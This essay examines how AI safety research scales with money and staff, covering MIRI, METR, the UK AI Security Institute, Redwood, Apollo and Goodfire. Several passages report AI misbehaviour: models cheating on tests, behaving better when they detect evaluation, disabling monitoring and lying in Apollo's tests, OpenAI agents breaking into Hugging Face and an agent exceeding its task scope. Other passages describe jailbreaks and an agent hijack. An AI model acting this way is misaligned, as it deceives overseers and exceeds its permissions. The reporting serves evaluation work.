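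The second change of mind came from events in 2023. Leading AI scientists and company heads signed a public statement on the risk of extinction, and an article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week. At a meeting in the US Senate, the majority leader asked Bourgon and the other guests how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. MIRI still thought its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

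Lisa Thiergart, one of Bourgon's colleagues, disagreed in a note to the announcement. She thought MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term was in research, and that it should hire more people for experiments. In her view, regulators and AI companies lacked technical evidence and safety standards more than they lacked public arguments.

MIRI did not make the change for lack of money. MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for about two years, and was spending almost as much as in 2019. It was also hiring again, but for communications and research on how governments could regulate AI. Its leaders had evidently decided that the marginal return was higher there. That judgement depends heavily on their belief that time was short, and someone who expected another 50 years could agree with them on everything else and still fund the theorists.

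### Why researchers might not stack

In 2023 Soares argued more generally that adding people had done so little for alignment because the strongest researchers don't speed up one another's work. In his view, the problem has a great many possible approaches, and people draw on very different intuitions. Only a few people have an intuition that could plausibly lead to a solution, and most can't make progress without one. Another researcher with a promising intuition will therefore probably start a new line of work instead of speeding up an existing one.

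Soares illustrated the consequence with a deliberately crude model in which every such researcher eventually succeeds, but only after 30 years of study along their own path. The field then has a solution 30 years after the first of them starts, however many others join later, because all of the work is serial.

The 2023 argument is compatible with his claim in 2018 that MIRI could use many more engineers. The engineers were going to help with directions that MIRI's leaders had already chosen, whereas the 2023 argument is about people capable of choosing one. Someone who believed both claims could conclude that a field should hire many assistants once it has found a direction worth pursuing and very few before then.

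One reader thought the field's habits were partly to blame. University researchers have to build on earlier work to get published, even if they would have more fun inventing their own version. Alignment researchers often post their ideas in online forums, where other users reward originality. The reader thought the field would have understood predictive AI systems several years sooner if it had built on the work of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who describes the brain as a system for making predictions.

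If that is right, researchers' efforts fail to add up partly because they duplicate each other's work, which funders and editors could reduce. MIRI's secrecy is the clearest example, since nobody outside could build on its 2017 programme or point out its mistakes. But if journals enforce the academic norm of building on earlier work, they will also discourage researchers from abandoning a bad approach. If Soares is right that most existing approaches avoid the hard part of the problem, building on them more efficiently would not help much.

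### Searching in parallel

Other readers accepted that researchers pursue different directions but saw this as a reason to want more researchers. Most directions will probably fail, and nobody can tell which until someone has tried them, so having more researchers raises the chance that at least one is on a good path. Soares partly agreed, since he too hoped that at least one researcher had a promising approach.

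The simplest way to quantify this reply is to treat each direction as either a success or a failure. If each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 directions and 98% with 400. If each has a 0.1% chance, the figures are 10% and 33%. The more pessimistic assumption comes closer to proportional scaling because two directions will rarely both succeed and make one of them redundant.

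Directions may also differ in how good they are. Suppose their values follow a power law with exponent α, so that the share of directions worth more than v falls in proportion to v^(−α). A smaller α means that the best directions are further ahead of the rest. The best of n directions is typically worth about as much as the level that only one direction in n exceeds. If the least valuable direction is worth 1, that level satisfies v^(−α) = 1/n, so

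v = n^(1/α)

If α is above 1, the expected value of the best direction grows at this same rate when n is large, so quadrupling the number of directions multiplies it by 4^(1/α). The gain is much smaller under a normal distribution, where extreme values are very rare.

| How directions vary in value | Effect of going from 100 directions to 400 |
|---|---|
| All are equally good, as in Soares's crude model | The best is no better |
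| Normal distribution | The best rises from about 2.5 to 3.0 standard deviations above average |
| Power law, α = 3 | The best is worth 1.6 times as much |
| Power law, α = 2 | The best is worth twice as much |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | The best is worth about 3.5 times as much |

If a direction's value is the speed of progress along it, then 1/α plays the same role as λ in the research production function. At α = 2, a field with four times as many directions would finish in half the time, even if no researcher helped any other. Soares's argument is therefore strongest if promising directions are all about equally slow, and weakest if a few are much faster than the rest. Nobody knows α for alignment research because nobody can yet say which directions have succeeded.

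The calculation may overstate the benefit of large groups. It assumes that the directions are independent, but researchers who learned the subject from the same people may share a mistaken assumption and fail together. It also depends on the number of directions, which may grow more slowly than the number of researchers. Some critics of rapid growth said that research groups were multiplying while almost all of their agendas were at least five years old. If four times as many researchers produced only one and a half times as many directions, the best direction would be worth 22% more at α = 2, instead of twice as much.

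One reader thought funders could increase the number of research directions without recruiting anyone new, by paying people to follow their own ideas. Most of the people this reader spoke to had research intuitions of their own but believed they had to fit into someone else's programme to get paid.

The most important omission is that somebody has to recognise the best direction. Suppose that the values of directions are normally distributed, and that people's errors in judging them vary as much as the true values do. The direction that looks best out of 400 would then be about 2.1 standard deviations above average, while the true best of 100 would be 2.5 above, so choosing from 100 directions with perfect judgement would beat choosing from 400 with this error-prone judgement. Real judgement may well be worse than the example assumes, since MIRI's leaders had inside knowledge of their programme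 and still took about three years to lose faith in it. It may improve if researchers find ways to test ideas sooner.

### The case for far more researchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined an alignment team at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that the world had barely tried to solve alignment. He accepted an estimate of about 300 alignment researchers, and thought perhaps 100,000 people worked on machine learning. By his count, about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff were on its team for aligning superhuman systems. He wrote that an effort of that size and quality could not have built GPT-4, so the failure to solve alignment was almost no evidence that the problem was too hard. He wanted the best machine learning researchers to work on it, with billion-dollar projects on the scale of the American programme to develop a COVID-19 vaccine.

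Slow progress by a few hundred people over a few years does not tell us much about what thousands could do over a decade, and this is the strongest version of the reply that the field is young. But Aschenbrenner did not want thousands of people to do what MIRI had done. He was very sceptical of abstract work on decision theory, and of Paul Christiano's attempt at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to solve the alignment problem with mathematical proofs. He thought researchers should use theory to pick methods that might still work on superhuman systems, and then test them on existing models. One of his examples was a method for detecting whether a model is being honest without relying on human judgements of its answers.

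Such experiments would give researchers a shared test of whether an idea works, so they could more easily build on one another's results and abandon bad directions. Aschenbrenner and Soares may therefore both be right about the work each had in mind. The crux is whether researchers can learn from experiments on today's models how a far more capable system would behave.

Opponents of rapid growth worried that some of the researchers they considered most likely to make a breakthrough were spending their time on newcomers, and that large fields tend to reward whatever is easy to measure. They expected 10,000 people to work busily on the field's existing confusions. Advocates of growth estimated that the field had about 150 researchers and answered that this was very unlikely to be the ideal number. Both sides can be right if the field is too small but can absorb only a few newcomers at a time.

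### Who works on aligning superintelligence

The number of people working on AI safety has grown since then, but it is unclear how much of that growth has gone into alignment. In June 2026, Nguyen and Barnett claimed in *PSA* that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. They listed only ARC, a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independent researchers. They thought most others in AI safety were doing indirect work, such as testing what models can do, assessing risks, designing policy, or making current models behave well. Some hoped to align the next generation of models well enough that those models could help align their successors.

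Nguyen and Barnett did not say this was a mistake, and neither of them worked on alignment. They later added that their original title was needlessly provocative and that they were not confident about where to draw the line.

Critics thought the boundary between alignment and other research had been drawn in the wrong place. One commenter on *PSA* estimated that a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work, including research on how to supervise capable systems, how training generalises to new situations, and what happens inside neural networks. They considered ARC's theoretical work among the most promising, but thought it would be a huge mistake to conclude that more incremental research did not help. Another commenter asked why an ambitious theory of neural networks should count as alignment when experiments on real ones did not.

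The disagreement is partly about how much alignment is needed. One commenter distinguished methods that would work at any level of capability from methods that would work on the first superintelligent systems. The second kind might be much easier to find, and might be enough if those systems had time to work out how to align their successors. On that view, hundreds of researchers making incremental improvements are working on the central problem. Anyone who thinks the methods must work at any level of capability will count far fewer researchers as working on it.

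The commenters also disagreed about whether theory can guide alignment work. One said that theoretical work was in a slump because companies had built capable AI by trial and error, without first understanding intelligence, and that alignment would probably develop in the same way. Another thought a theory-first solution would be very hard to find but still preferred to look for one, because an experiment on a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone. Alignment can use a great many engineers if trial and error can work, but otherwise it still needs people who can find a new direction. The field has not yet found a reliable way to use money to get more of these people.

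## Production-line research: genome sequencing and the testing of AI systems

MIRI doubled its research team before its leaders knew whether they had chosen the right direction. The scientists of the Human Genome Project were sure of theirs. They wanted to find the order of the roughly three billion chemical units, called bases, that make up human DNA. The US government began the project in October 1990 and planned to spend about $3 billion over 15 years. In April 2003, more than two years early, its scientists and their partners abroad announced that they had finished. The project cost the US $2.7 billion in 1991 prices.

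### How the sequencing centres worked

Twenty centres in six countries did the sequencing, and the five largest produced most of it. Sequencing machines in the 1990s could read only about 500 bases at a time. Technicians therefore cut the DNA into overlapping pieces of about 150,000 bases, grew copies of each piece in bacteria, and broke the copies at random into fragments short enough to read. A computer then reassembled each piece by matching the overlapping ends of its fragments.

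A centre in Cambridgeshire could work on one chromosome while a centre in St. Louis worked on another. The centres agreed to allow no more than one error in 10,000 bases, a limit they could check piece by piece. They also put new sequence online within 24 hours, so nobody had to repeat the work.

The project produced most of its sequence late. Researchers spent much of the first eight years mapping the chromosomes, improving their methods and running pilot projects. In early 1999 they had a draft of about 10% of the genome, and about 15 months later they had more than 90%. By then the centres were reading 1,000 bases a second, day and night. The cost of a finished base fell more than 100-fold, from about $10 at the start of the project to less than 9 cents at the end.

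We can't work out λ from this record, because faster machines and robots raised each worker's output while the centres were also expanding. From 1998, competition from a company called Celera also gave the centres another reason to hurry. But once the methods were ready, the centres could turn more money into more sequence within months, because everyone knew what a finished genome would be, the pieces could be sequenced separately, and a laboratory could tell whether it had read a piece correctly.

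The production line could not finish about 8% of the genome, which is so repetitive that its fragments look alike and a computer could not place them in order. Hiring more technicians to run the old machines would not have helped. Researchers completed these regions only in 2022, with machines that could read much longer stretches.

Much of the work of testing AI systems looks similar to genome sequencing, although this is an inference from how people organise the two. One team can test whether a model helps with biological weapons while another tests whether it can hack, and a program can often score the results. The main difference is that the genome stayed the same length while sequencing centres read it. AI companies release more capable models every few months, so old tests become too easy, and nobody has a complete list of the dangerous things a model might do.

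### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set aside £100 million in 2023 for a taskforce on advanced AI. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth took charge that June, he found only one full-time frontier AI researcher in the department. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025.

| Date | Money | Technical staff | Models tested since November 2023 |
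|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million to start | One researcher in June | Testing begins |
| 2024 | | More than 30 by May | 16 by the end of the year |
| 2025 | About £66 million a year | More than 100 | More than 30 by December |

In 2025 the Institute advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000. For the most senior posts, over half of the salary was a special allowance on top of civil service pay. AI companies can pay several times as much, but the Institute still recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as chief scientist, and Jade Leung of OpenAI as chief technology officer. It could offer them early access to unreleased models, help from the intelligence services, and priority use of government computers.

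The Institute's technical staff roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, but it tested about as many models in its second year as in its first. The new staff may still have been useful, because AI companies decide how many models to release, and the Institute tested each one in more ways, covering chemistry and biology, hacking, the ability to act without supervision, and the strength of safeguards against misuse. Some of its budget also went to other work, such as grants to outside researchers.

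Testing each model has also become harder. The Institute's experts look for "universal jailbreaks", which are ways of phrasing requests that get past a model's safeguards on a range of harmful questions. By December 2025 they had found one in every system they tested. Finding one for biological misuse took them about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. The safeguards had improved, but the same finding took roughly 40 times as much expert labour. Like the chip industry, a testing institute may have to grow just to keep producing results at the same rate.

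### One test from threat to score

One of the Institute's hacking tests addresses the threat that a criminal or a hostile state could use AI to take over a company's computer network. Security specialists first work out what such an attack would involve. Engineers then build a simulated network in which the attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it. They give a model hacking tools and a fixed amount of computing, let it make ten attempts, and count the steps it completes.

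In April 2026 the Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, had completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the whole attack in three of its ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had averaged 16 steps. Somebody then has to interpret the scores. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could take over a well-defended company.

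More staff would speed up the middle of this process. A second team can build a second network at the same time as the first, and ten people can read the records of ten attempts at once. The attempts need computing power more than people. The first and last steps depend on a few specialists who understand both real attacks and AI, and adding engineers does not produce more of these specialists.

### METR and the shortage of long tasks

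METR, a non-profit based in Berkeley, has the best-documented example of a test that could not keep up with the models. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its main measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

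p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and h is the time horizon. The constant β (beta) sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

If every human time t were double its true value, h would be doubled too. METR therefore pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks. In January 2026, it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR 2026). But it had measured human times for only five of those 31, one fewer than before, and used estimates for the rest.

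The extra tasks made the measurements more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the margin of error fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February, describes the enlarged suite as already "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. METR can't locate a model's horizon without tasks that the model often fails. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

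METR also struggled to test every model. It runs each task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs per model. These should take a day, but METR says they usually take at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repair, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. It had published no horizon for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Cheating can also leave the result in doubt. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat.

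### What money could fix

The missing human times look like a problem that money could solve. Suppose each of the 26 tasks needs three successful 12-hour attempts, at $150 an hour. The total would be 936 hours and about $140,000. METR counts only successful attempts, so it would also have to pay for some failures, but even three times this sum would be small compared with the UK Institute's budget. Money could also pay for more engineers to repair tasks and more reviewers to check for cheating, and METR was already hiring heavily in early 2026.

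Longer tasks bring back the problem of serial time. A task that takes a person four months to complete takes at least four months to time, however many people METR hires. According to METR's January figures, the models' horizon had been doubling about every 131 days since 2023, so it would roughly double while METR timed one such task. METR can use experts' estimates instead, as it did for most of its long tasks, but those estimates are hard to check.

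Tasks also become harder to score as they become more realistic. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work, and so make AI look more capable than it is. METR has also found that models do much worse when people judge the whole of their work than when a program scores it. But human scoring slows testing. If 30 open-ended tasks had six runs each and an expert needed two hours to mark each run, testing each new model would take 360 hours of expert time.

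METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026 in a post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One task asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. So for now, METR can use AI to run and check many tests, but not to make up for its shortage of good test designers.

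Another problem in testing still needs research more than labour. METR says that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave better as a result. METR might be able to build simulations realistic enough to go undetected, but it is unsure whether this is feasible. Until someone finds a way to prevent detection, ten times as many tests of a model's behaviour could all give the same misleading result.

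### Access to the companies

Outside testers also depend on what a developer lets them see. METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 before its release by running five tasks over ten business days, using remote access to the model under an unpaid agreement. GovAI, the governance centre that began at FHI, argues in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this sort of testing misses risks that depend on how a company uses and supervises AI internally. It recommends placing independent evaluators inside companies continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

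With deeper access, METR staff spent several months investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In a report published in November, they estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed. Data on unreleased models made this much harder to believe. Outside testers could not have supplied that data, however many there were, and readers still can't see some of the evidence because Anthropic had it removed from the published report.

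In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI's own descriptions, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

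| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with restricted access to employees |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run, but the scope is narrower than it had proposed |
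| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment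 and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

These terms limit how much extra staff can achieve. As long as the agreement covers only six people from Apollo Research, a seventh can't work inside OpenAI. But access isn't much use without enough staff either. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More people or more days would probably have produced a better investigation.

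Access and staff are therefore more useful together than separately. If companies give evaluators more access, evaluators will be able to use many more people than they can now, and they will need money to pay them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot apart from computing, equipment and workspace, so the salaries have to come from elsewhere. Donors can pay the salaries, but only the companies, or governments with the power to compel them, can grant the access.

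### Whether testing makes AI safer

Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that more money should go to testing, because measuring a danger does not reduce it.

Some tests have led to repairs. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre's experts found two security flaws and combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The UK Institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse and produced more than a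 dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing its policy enforcement, its engineering and, in some cases, the training of its models. These accounts come from OpenAI, which has a reason to present the partnerships as a success, but they describe specific faults and repairs.

Tests can also affect whether a company releases a model. OpenAI held back its next Astra model in autumn 2026 because the new agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Rules depend on tests too. European Union law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a regulator can't enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities if nobody can measure them.

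The reply is stronger for faults that a developer can repair than for dangers that come from a model's general ability. After METR's investigation of Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. A finding like that makes people safer only if the company or a government acts on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing AI. For a funder, the return on another tester therefore depends partly on who has promised to act on the results.

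Outsiders still know little about how AI companies decide whether to release models. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would see how OpenAI's test results affect its release decisions.

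## Startup-style research: Redwood Research, Apollo Research and Goodfire

Redwood Research, Apollo Research and Goodfire each hired people and raised money before anyone knew whether their approach to AI safety would work. All three run experiments on AI systems, so they could find out sooner than MIRI's theorists when a method had failed. Experiments helped them less in deciding how fast to grow.

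| Year | Redwood Research | Apollo Research | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Starts its first project in August; has ten staff by October | | |
| 2022 | Publishes its first main results and turns to a second research area | | |
| 2023 | Has shrunk to ten researchers by March | Founded in London in May | |
| 2024 | | Publishes tests in which leading models deceive people | Founded in San Francisco; raises $7 million |
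| 2025 | | Several interpretability researchers leave for Goodfire | Raises $50 million |
| 2026 | | Agrees to test models inside OpenAI | Raises $150 million |

### Redwood's expansion and contraction

Redwood began in Berkeley under Nate Thomas, Buck Shlegeris and Bill Zito. Thomas had a doctorate in physics, and Shlegeris was a software engineer who had spent two years at MIRI. In an early forum comment, Thomas said that Redwood would ask alignment researchers across the field for project ideas, hire people to work on them, and provide managers and operational support. This was closer to a production line than a startup, because many of the ideas would come from outside Redwood. He speculated that if the field grew from about 100 people to 1,000, organisations focused on alignment could employ half of them.

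The first project aimed to make one kind of failure extremely rare (*Redwood Research's current project*, 2021). The team trained a classifier to reject any story continuation in which somebody got hurt. People then searched for injuries it had missed, and the team retrained it on what they found. In September 2022, Redwood staff reported that they had fallen well short of their target, because they could still find failures by sampling stories at random. Even so, the classifier was fairly robust. Thomas needed special tools to fool it, whereas he could fool a Meta model, built with similar methods to judge sentiment, by hand in about ten minutes.

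Redwood then moved into interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. One paper traced how a small language model predicts which name completes a sentence. Redwood also developed causal scrubbing, a way to check such explanations by replacing the parts of a model's computation that supposedly don't matter and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Redwood temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people for interpretability projects, but by March 2023 it was moving away from the subject.

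Open Philanthropy's first four grants to Redwood Research totaled $9.42 million. By March 2023 Redwood had received about $21 million from all its funders, a third of it for Constellation, an office it ran for several AI safety groups. Redwood had ten staff in October 2021. At its peak it had 15 researchers, or 20 with interns, and after several rounds of layoffs and other departures it had ten.

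Thomas concluded in 2023 that Redwood's most important mistake had been trying to grow too quickly. Its leaders did not have a very clear idea of the research they wanted to produce, and had not yet built an organisation that reliably produced it. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and a Redwood board member, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra had both warned Thomas about this several times. Thomas had worried that waiting for clarity in such a confusing field would slow Redwood's learning and leave people without a chance to contribute, but he later decided he had been wrong. His account is better evidence than most founders' accounts because he had good reason to tell a more flattering story.

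Thomas was replying to a group of anonymous critics who thought Redwood could have done the same research for $4 million to $8 million over two years, and that with more senior machine learning researchers it would have avoided some disruptive changes of direction. They also said that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, without 3.5 times the output. Excluding the money for Constellation, Redwood had about 2.3 times the center's funding, and it paid its engineers several times what a university pays a doctoral student.

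Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, thought the critics' method would make any ambitious programme look bad in its early years. People had told him that many of his most successful projects would predictably fail. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* objected that an organisation can't easily answer anonymous accusers. But Thomas's own account confirms the critics' central complaint about growth.

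Redwood's spending also helped other organisations, a benefit left out when its papers are compared with its budget. By spring 2023, the team that became METR had three employees and two people on work trials who had come through Redwood's training and recruitment programmes. The team had also used Constellation's offices while getting started.

### Apollo's narrower start

In *Announcing Apollo Research*, Hobbhahn (2023) said the new group would work on strategic deception, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but does not. He was finishing a doctorate in machine learning when he co-founded Apollo, and was 27 when Prospect profiled him that autumn in *Can we make AI safe*.

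Apollo Research had one team that tested how models behave and another that studied their internal workings. In August 2023, it planned to make two to four job offers for the testing team, depending on funding and the candidates. In December 2024, it published tests in which several leading models, pursuing a goal the testers had set, tried to disable monitoring or lied about what they had done. By mid-2025, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq, who had guided the interpretability work, had moved to Goodfire, and Apollo was concentrating on deception by models.

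Apollo therefore dropped a method but kept working on its original problem, while Redwood was still looking for the kind of research it wanted to do. This probably made it easier for Apollo to decide whom to hire. But AI companies were also releasing more capable models each year and had more reason to want Apollo's tests, so the comparison doesn't show that Apollo's founders were better at managing growth.

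### Goodfire and venture capital

Goodfire sells interpretability products. Two of its founders, Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, had already built a recruiting software business, and the third, Tom McGrath, had studied the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind. Their first product, Ember, let developers find features inside a model, such as one that responds to a particular topic, and strengthen or weaken them. Investors put $50 million into Goodfire in 2025, more than twice what Redwood had received from all its donors by March 2023. A 2026 investment valued the company at $1.25 billion.

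Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies and expect most of them to fail. If nine investments out of ten return nothing, the tenth has to return 30 times its cost for the investors to triple their money. They are looking for a few very large successes, so they can give a company several years to do research before it earns much. The company can also offer its staff shares, which helps it compete with the salaries at large AI companies. Hobbhahn pointed out in 2023 that there were also many more venture capitalists than donors interested in AI safety.

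In return, investors want a product and the prospect of very fast growth. A company that earned a modest income by checking models for dangerous goals might serve its customers well but disappoint its investors. Customers also have their own priorities. In 2025 Goodfire worked with the Arc Institute, a non-profit biology laboratory, on a model trained on DNA. The methods may also work on other models, but a biologist has no particular reason to pay for research on whether a chatbot is deceiving its developer.

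Hobbhahn advised founders to check that their strategy fits what their investors want, and to be honest with investors about their own goals. He also acknowledged that interpretability research can make AI more capable. Investors may accept risks that a safety researcher should refuse, because they can lose only the money they invested, while the public could be seriously harmed if a safety company sped up the development of a dangerous system.

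### Hobbhahn's case for more organisations

Four months after launching Apollo, Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that existing groups could not grow fast enough to employ the capable people who were applying to them. He guessed that there were twice as many such people as places if he counted only those who could contribute within a month of starting, and 20 times as many if he included those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He based these figures on his impressions of Apollo's applicants and of people other groups had rejected. He said that he had no solid method and that, as a founder, he was biased.

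He thought new organisations would be worth funding even if more than half failed, because many of their staff could not otherwise work on AI safety and would take useful skills to their next job. He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people between $100,000 and $300,000 per person for a year, or at most $1.5 million per group. A group could also start with a trial of about six months and disband if it found nothing promising.

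Hobbhahn thought founders could start without a great research agenda and repeat or extend other people's experiments until they had their own ideas. He considered Redwood mostly a success because, even on the least favourable view, it had trained many talented researchers.

He also compared the field's 100 to 500 full-time workers with the 130,000 who worked on the Manhattan Project. The comparison may show how much effort a hard problem can eventually need. But it is a poor guide to how many people a young field can use, because most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran plants after physicists had worked out that a bomb needed enriched uranium or plutonium.

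Hobbhahn may also have underestimated how much failed groups hold back other groups. His higher estimate of the talent gap assumes good mentoring, and he agreed that mentors were scarce. He expected junior researchers to become mentors by trying, and some surely would. But every new group also needs advice from the same few experienced people, and advising a group that fails leaves them less time for one that might succeed.

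### Whether the field undervalues founders

In November 2025 Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, argued that AI safety gives too little status to founders and people who build up the field, compared with researchers and prolific writers. He thought that, as a result, potential founders choose research or leave, and new researchers have too few places to work. Applications to MATS were growing much faster than the number of researchers working in the field.

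Kidd saw several causes. People who worry about AI tend to be sceptical and cautious, which doesn't suit the early days of a company. Interviewers and career advisers pay more attention to researchers than to founders. Funders have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations, while the leading AI companies were growing two- or threefold every year. He wanted funders to invite proposals for specific new organisations, and career advisers to present founding as a career in its own right. He declared a conflict of interest as a founder and said he had less evidence for some claims than he would have liked.

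One critic replied that the problem was not a shortage of people. Anyone who just wanted a bigger field could join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or another large employer and help it recruit, though the critic thought growth at many of these organisations would do harm. In the critic's experience, the best organisations were founded by people who also wrote a lot and came to understand the problem well while running them, though even this did not predict success very reliably.

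Another commenter thought founders usually needed experience in the field, because they have to make hard judgements without a mentor and may never find out they were wrong. They could hardly think of a successful organisation without at least one experienced co-founder. Apollo was only a partial exception, since Hobbhahn had never run anything before but Sharkey had already published interpretability research. A third commenter saw little value in a fifth testing company or a fourth interpretability laboratory, and wanted founders to look for problems nobody was working on.

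Kidd's supporters reasonably answered that a founder has a larger individual impact, for better or worse, than someone who joins an existing group. The person who joins often displaces another capable applicant, while a new group might not exist without its founder.

Redwood's history supports the critics on research organisations. It had ambitious founders, generous funding and endorsements from leading figures in the field, but its growth went wrong because its leaders had not decided what they were trying to produce. Kidd's argument is more convincing for training programmes and shared offices, where founders know roughly what to provide and can see whether people use it.

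### Managers and operations leads

*Scaling organisations making AI go well* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker. In both, AI safety organisations said the hardest posts to fill were in senior management and operations, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff, and programme or people manager. One expert found it much harder to hire good programme managers than researchers, because fewer people applied.

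In 2023 Hobbhahn had written that he was not worried about operations, because plenty of capable people wanted such jobs and outside firms could help. The two views are compatible, because small and large organisations need different kinds of help. A group of five can pay an outside firm to handle its payroll and taxes, but an organisation growing from 40 people to 80, as one non-profit in the review plans to do, needs managers who can decide what the new staff should work on. If each manager can supervise six people, 40 recruits need about seven new managers.

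Higher salaries attract experienced managers from other industries, but many of them do not get through the application process. According to 80,000 Hours, employers want senior staff who understand AI safety well enough to stand in for the organisation's leaders, for example by drawing up a budget that allows for very rapid AI progress. People can rarely prove they have this understanding until they have worked in the field, and busy staff are reluctant to spend time teaching them.

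Many organisations therefore promote junior employees instead, as 80,000 Hours notes on the EA Forum. Those employees then have less time for their existing work. If the non-profit with 40 staff promoted all seven managers from within, more than a sixth of its current employees would have to change roles just as it began to train the newcomers. The shortage should ease as the promoted employees gain experience.

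### People who own a problem

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has a more general explanation of why some projects succeed. In an undated note to colleagues, Karnofsky calls it the "DRI-centric worldview", after the Silicon Valley term "directly responsible individual". On this view, important results nearly always come from someone who is obsessed with a problem and has almost always spent more than 1,000 hours on it, even in a new field. Karnofsky's reason is that any real change involves many small obstacles, and only a person who gives the problem full attention will deal with them all.

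This view implies that clever people achieve little with side projects, and that handing an idea to someone else to carry out rarely works. Karnofsky is also sceptical of prizes, which tend to attract people who make one quick attempt. He endorses the view with reservations, and warns that he wrote the note carelessly and that readers should not defer to it.

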